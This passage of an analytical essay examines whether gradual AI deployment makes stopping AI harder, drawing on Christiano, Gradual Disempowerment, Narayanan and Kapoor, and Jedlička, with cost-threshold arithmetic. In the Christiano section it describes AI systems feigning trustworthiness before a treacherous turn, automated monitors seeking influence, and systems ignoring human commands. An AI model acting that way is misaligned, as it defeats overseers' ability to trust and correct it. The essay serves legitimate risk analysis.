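Anthropic's essay also proposed five principles for a federal law: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and safety standards that get stricter as models become more capable. The law would let regulators stop a company from training or using a model that failed to meet the standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people.

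A law would address the two firms' problem directly, because neither would fall behind the other by being careful. The companies can therefore consistently ask for regulation while refusing to stop alone. But they would also benefit from some of these rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. The accusation is somewhat plausible for costly audits, but much less so for limits on the most capable models, which few small companies could build anyway.

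Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic plans to extend its delay if its safeguards are still inadequate in January, but it will judge that itself, and its competitors are free to continue.

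## Whether gradual deployment makes stopping harder

While companies and governments debate whether to slow down, people keep finding new uses for the AI systems they already have. Sceptics think this gradual spread makes a takeover less likely, because people meet each problem while it is small and can correct it before they hand more work to AI. People who fear a takeover think the spread makes one more likely, because each new use makes people more dependent on AI and increases the harm that switching it off would do to them. By the time people understand the danger, stopping may do more harm than they are willing to accept.

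The history of the car supports both claims. Cars spread over decades, which gave engineers and legislators time to learn from accidents and introduce seat belts, driving tests and speed limits. Over the same decades, people built suburbs that are hard to live in without a car.

### The risk that would justify stopping

Suppose there is a probability p that an AI system will cause a disaster unless people stop it. If the disaster would do damage D and stopping the system would cost C, then stopping is worthwhile when

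pD > C, which means p > C/D.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system might do 1,000 units of harm if left running. While few people use it, switching it off might do 5 units of harm, so a 0.5 per cent risk is enough to justify stopping. If people come to rely on it and switching it off would do 200 units of harm, the risk must reach 20 per cent. On these figures, an official who puts the risk at 10 per cent would be right to switch the system off in the first case and leave it running in the second.

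Dependence raises the threshold only when the cost of stopping grows by a larger factor than the damage. Sceptics can reply that the damage grows with deployment too, since a system that runs power grids can do more harm than one that drafts letters. If the damage rises to 5,000, the threshold falls from 20 to 4 per cent, which is still eight times the original because the cost has grown fortyfold and the damage only fivefold.

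Whether people would stop the system also depends on how bad they think a takeover would be. Someone who counts a takeover as a loss of 100,000 would stop the system at a risk of 0.2 per cent, even at the later cost of stopping. Dependence affects people more if they expect a smaller disaster or would have to pay for the shutdown themselves.

People also learn as the system spreads. Suppose they initially estimate the chance of disaster at 0.4 per cent, just below the threshold, and receive one warning before each later stage. A weak warning doubles their estimate of the odds, and a strong one multiplies it by ten.

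| Stage | Damage | Cost of stopping | Risk that justifies stopping | Estimate after weak warnings | Estimate after strong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Late | 5,000 | 200 | 4% | 1.6% | 29% |

When warnings are weak, people become four times as worried but never think stopping is worthwhile. They would stop at the middle stage if the warnings were strong. So slow deployment helps if evidence of danger grows faster than dependence on AI, but many of the warnings in 2026 were ambiguous.

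Organisations such as hospitals and banks could also lower the cost of stopping by keeping staff who can work without AI. If this cut the late cost from 200 to 50, the threshold would fall from 4 to 1 per cent. But each organisation would have to pay those staff every year for an emergency that might never come, while its competitors could save money by not keeping them.

### Signs of dependence in 2026

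ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* asked people in the security industry what a compulsory shutdown would do to businesses. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said it could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thought smaller companies were at greater risk, because many of them probably depend on the same few frontier models. These forecasts come from people who sell security products, and nobody has yet tested the forecasts with a long shutdown.

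ITPro also reports on a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had expected 60 per cent. The survey provides little evidence of what organisations would lose by stopping an agent, but it suggests that many businesses have started using agents without preparing to do without them.

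Barlet advises companies not to rely on a single provider. A second provider would help if a government withdrew one model, as happened in mid-2026 when Anthropic's foreign customers lost access. But the fallback would be another AI model, so it would not help if the danger came from advanced AI in general and every provider had to stop.

Attachment to a model can make people resist its withdrawal even when little work depends on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many users complained that OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. But OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to replace it, and might not have restored it if the model had been dangerous.

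Dependence on AI is perhaps most worrying among the people who oversee it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI used agents to test its defences. These uses are sensible, but switching off the best models would also take away some of the tools people use to check the others.

### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an influential account of how such reliance could end badly. Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two problems that could develop as AI spreads through the economy. He doubted the usual picture of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

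One problem comes from using AI to pursue easily measured goals. A campaign can test thousands of messages and keep those that win a candidate the most votes. Trial and error is much harder to use for helping a voter judge whether the candidate would make society better, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. AI improves both kinds of work, but Christiano expects it to improve the measurable kind faster.

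At first, better figures usually reflect better results. A police force that has to reduce reported crime may begin by catching more burglars. With more powerful AI, it might find that discouraging victims from reporting burglaries lowers the figure even more. People can notice this and choose a better measure, and for a while these corrections work. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to fix by their own reasoning. They then need AI to design the fixes, which they have to judge by something they can measure.

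Training may also produce systems that seek influence. Such a system might behave well to gain wider use, as it would before a treacherous turn. Choosing the systems that seem most trustworthy would then also reward skill at appearing trustworthy. Once AI systems can outthink the people who watch them, the monitoring has to be automated, and the automated monitors might also seek influence.

In Christiano's account, this becomes dangerous once people depend on automated systems so much that they could not recover from a widespread failure. Until then, an influence-seeking system gains most by remaining useful, but afterward it might gain more from such a failure. A war or a serious cyberattack could make a few systems fail, and those failures could cause others. A takeover could also happen without visible destruction, if generals gave an order and the automated systems under their command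 ignored it.

Christiano thinks protection against this would require a large and possibly very expensive effort to rely less on machines. He adds that if small failures are handled well, people might never see a medium-sized one, and so might not agree to pay for that effort.

A reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a breakdown, so they would have reason to police one another. This is plausible if those systems are doing well and have different goals. But they would be protecting their own position, which might not involve giving control back to people.

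Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the comments that the slow phase would last. He thought that if people still had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, and that if they could no longer do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that people might lose the ability to steer society only a short time, perhaps about a year, before AI took over by force. He also said that people would most likely solve enough of the problem to avoid a catastrophe.

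Gradual deployment could make stopping AI easier by giving people time to learn from small failures, or harder by giving them time to become dependent on it. Both arguments are weaker if the important changes happen within a year or so, because that leaves less time for either.

### How people could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over the work that gave them leverage. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none was misaligned or sought power.

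The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by being needed. Nobody has seen how the institutions would behave without that influence.

People matter to the economy as workers and as customers. Consumer spending is around 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of that output goes to pay for labour. A café makes coffee the way its customers like it because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money goes to whoever owns or supplies the AI.

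Employers would have reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy a trained AI system, whereas a person takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly do not apply to AI. The change could speed up because students would avoid professions they expected AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would give employers another reason to automate.

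Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers earn 60 of it. If output grows to 1,000 while the workers' share falls to 6 per cent, they still earn 60. They can buy as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because they direct a much smaller share of what the economy produces. If AI companies then bid land and energy up to three times their former price, the same 60 buys only a third as much of either. Some people can no longer afford to live, and the disempowerment has become absolute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces a similar path from AI capability through lost jobs to unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after deployment, through managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

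Owning the AI companies may not be enough for people to keep their power during rapid change. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were human too, so the example does not show that power would pass to AI.

People matter in culture because ideas have needed them to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates, an idea could spread widely without doing people any good. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models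 then readily behaved in similar ways. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because AI models could reproduce it.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats its citizens badly risks losing revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its people to one funded by oil, which often has less reason to listen to its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. If AI companies provided most of the revenue and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore public opinion with little risk. Elections might continue, but AI systems would draft the laws, advise the ministers and carry out their decisions.

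Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why the economy, culture and the state might not correct one another, so that a democratic state, for example, might not protect workers when the economy stopped needing them. First, companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which helps them automate more. Second, fixing a problem in one of the three can create a weakness in another. Suppose the government taxes AI profits and pays every household an income. Households can then buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have more power over what they read.

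Direct limits on AI, such as rules that keep people in important jobs, cost money, and the more they cost, the more companies gain by evading them. A country that imposes them may also fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, though possibly useful ones. They think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

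They explain how the process could happen but do not estimate how likely it is or how long it would take. Their case also depends on AI becoming better than people at almost every kind of work. If people still did even a few essential jobs that AI could not do, they would keep some leverage.

### Why no single moment need cause alarm

Suppose people hand over 2 per cent of the decisions they still make to AI every month. After ten years they would make only 9 per cent of the decisions they made at the start, since

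0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.09.

Under gradual deployment, each month would look much like the one before, and each transfer of tasks to AI might be a good idea on its own. For example, a hospital that lets AI schedule appointments may well shorten its patients' waits.

Early results could also be encouraging. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. Workers in that economy would hear warnings about AI while their pay was rising. Christiano also expects people to become richer for a time, with real gains, and well-informed observers to disagree about whether things are going well. The harms would resemble corporate lobbying and misleading official statistics, which people already know about and tolerate.

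The awareness argument assumes that somebody will at some point recognise a takeover, but if humans lose control gradually, there may be no intruder or incident to detect. The public might sense that something was wrong and vote for change, but Christiano doubts that its demands would address the actual problem.

People can notice slow changes if they measure them, as they do with thermometers for climate warming that nobody can feel from one month to the next. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Publishing these figures could alert people to a gradual change when no single event does. The figures would work best if officials did not have to meet targets for them, because targets would make the figures subject to Christiano's first problem.

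### Whether AI is a normal technology

The main argument that gradual spread will keep people in control comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should continue to control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

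Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital then has to buy a product based on it, retrain staff and satisfy regulators and insurers. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models. He and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades.

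Early usage figures gave them some support. In September 2025 they pointed out that, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. A reader replied that most people ask for recipes or help with an email, which don't need such a model. The figure also predates the agents of 2026, so it is weak evidence about how dependent people are now.

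Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay gives people many chances to intervene. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, a model that improved its own design would still lack a licence to practise medicine. They also expect companies to keep control of their AI for commercial reasons, because a poorly controlled system would make too many expensive mistakes. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this prediction.

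Kulveit and colleagues predict the opposite, that companies which insist on close human oversight will lose to those that do not. Both predictions could come true at different times. Suppose it costs $5 to have a person check an AI system's decision, and a mistake costs $1,000. Checking pays for itself if it catches more than one mistake in every 200 decisions. A company with an unreliable system will keep the person, but as the system improves, the company will save money by removing the check. If the remaining mistakes mostly harm other people, the company may remove it too early.

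*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this would not make AI like earlier technologies. The criticism is fair, because slow adoption does not imply lasting human control. People adopted electricity slowly and now could not do without it. Aguirre, in *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off*, makes the same point about the internet and social media, and thinks AI may one day be equally hard to turn off.

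Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that people depend on electricity and still control it, because they decide what to use it for and it makes no decisions itself. Whether AI is comparable depends on how people use it. A town that relies on AI to forecast demand for water can still choose its own policies. If the town relies on AI to choose the policies and has nobody left who understands them, the comparison with electricity no longer holds.

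The 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against part of the argument because it began in an internal test. AI can therefore do harm before deployment, when slow adoption offers no protection. The harm was limited, though, and doing harm during a test is far from controlling an economy.

According to the discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Agents now come much closer to this than they did then, but developers have had to restrict and monitor them heavily, so it is debatable whether they have met his condition.

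### Whether people would resist first

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He thinks AI could cause great disruption but doubts that people would gradually lose power without resisting. He argues that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* describe the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, and that they treat the public almost as spectators.

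He describes several mechanisms that could interrupt or divert the decline. People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who blame AI for lost jobs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. Opposition would also prompt people whose income depended on AI to organise in its defence.

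Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly, and China's government tightly controls companies, so neither would necessarily follow the United States. If some societies kept people in important roles, the loss of influence would not be global. Psychology could divide people further, with some growing attached to AI companions and others resenting a system that watched them or told them what to do. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat.

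His historical examples support the claim that disruptive technology provokes conflict. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. The printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation, and so contributed to the religious wars that followed.

The historical cases are much weaker evidence that resistance would leave people in control. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The British government made it a capital offence in 1812, and textile factories continued to spread. He also notes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. He uses the cases to show that a smooth decline is not the only possible future, and doesn't claim that they will repeat.

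Another of Jedlička's examples partly supports the people he criticises. In the 1840s, British railway companies were building tracks of different widths, and Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. Once companies had laid thousands of miles of track, changing the width would have been extremely expensive. Jedlička uses the case to show that a political decision can direct a technology, but it also shows how early choices become hard to reverse, which is the worry about dependence. He also mentions that the dangers of fossil fuels became clear only after people had come to rely on them.

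Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". Many writers use "singularity" for a point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. He argues that expecting such a point could cause an upheaval before it arrived, if enough people and institutions acted on that expectation to change how AI developed. The forecast would then be self-defeating. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 offer some early support for his argument, although fear of losing control was not the voters' main motive.

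In response to predictions of revolt, Kulveit and colleagues argue that protest has worked partly because governments need the protesters' labour and taxes, and because soldiers may side with the protesters. AI could remove governments' need for that labour, those taxes and human soldiers, and could also help them detect unrest before it spreads. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues give conflict too little attention, but he agrees that people's past success in correcting such problems doesn't guarantee success against AI systems cleverer than humans.

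Much then depends on when the conflict comes. In 2023 Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI after striking for almost five months, at a time when studios could not replace them. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. But a strike by the same workers would achieve much less after their employers had learned to manage without them. A slow decline therefore gives people more time to resist, but their resistance weakens the longer they wait.
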